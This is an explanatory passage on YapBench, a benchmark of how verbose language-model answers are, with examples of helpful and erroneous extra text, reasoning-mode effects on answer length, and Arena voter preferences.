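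Some of the extra text is useful because it makes an answer more explicit. Asked for the largest desert in the world, Gemini 3 Pro said Antarctica and explained that low precipitation, not heat, defines a desert. Without that explanation, many readers would think the answer was wrong. Borisov and colleagues' method counts the explanation as excess, along with the list of the three largest deserts that followed it.

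Extra text can also introduce errors. Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury as the smallest planet in the solar system, and that one word would have been enough. It also gave Mercury's diameter as 4,879 km, then falsely added that Pluto, at 2,377 km, is larger. YapBench doesn't check correctness, so it penalizes this sentence no more than a true one of the same length.

Some models have a verbosity setting. Because Arena's voters disagree, such a setting suits them better than a single default, provided that people find it and adjust it to the question. Some models can also reason before they answer. Borisov and colleagues' leaderboard compares these reasoning modes but not verbosity settings, and reasoning had no consistent effect. It hardly changed the average for GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5, lowered it from 426 to 215 for DeepSeek-V3.2, and raised it from 267 to 800 for Qwen-Plus.

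YapBench measures how long answers are but doesn't test whether users mind the length. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked 68th of its 76 models for brevity, but when Fradkin and colleagues compared ten models in detail, it had the highest average utility for Arena's voters. If each user could use only one of the ten, it would be the best choice for an estimated 47%. Voters may like it for other reasons and put up with the length, and few of them ask only for a single fact. But a developer who relied on their votes would see little reason to make answers shorter.
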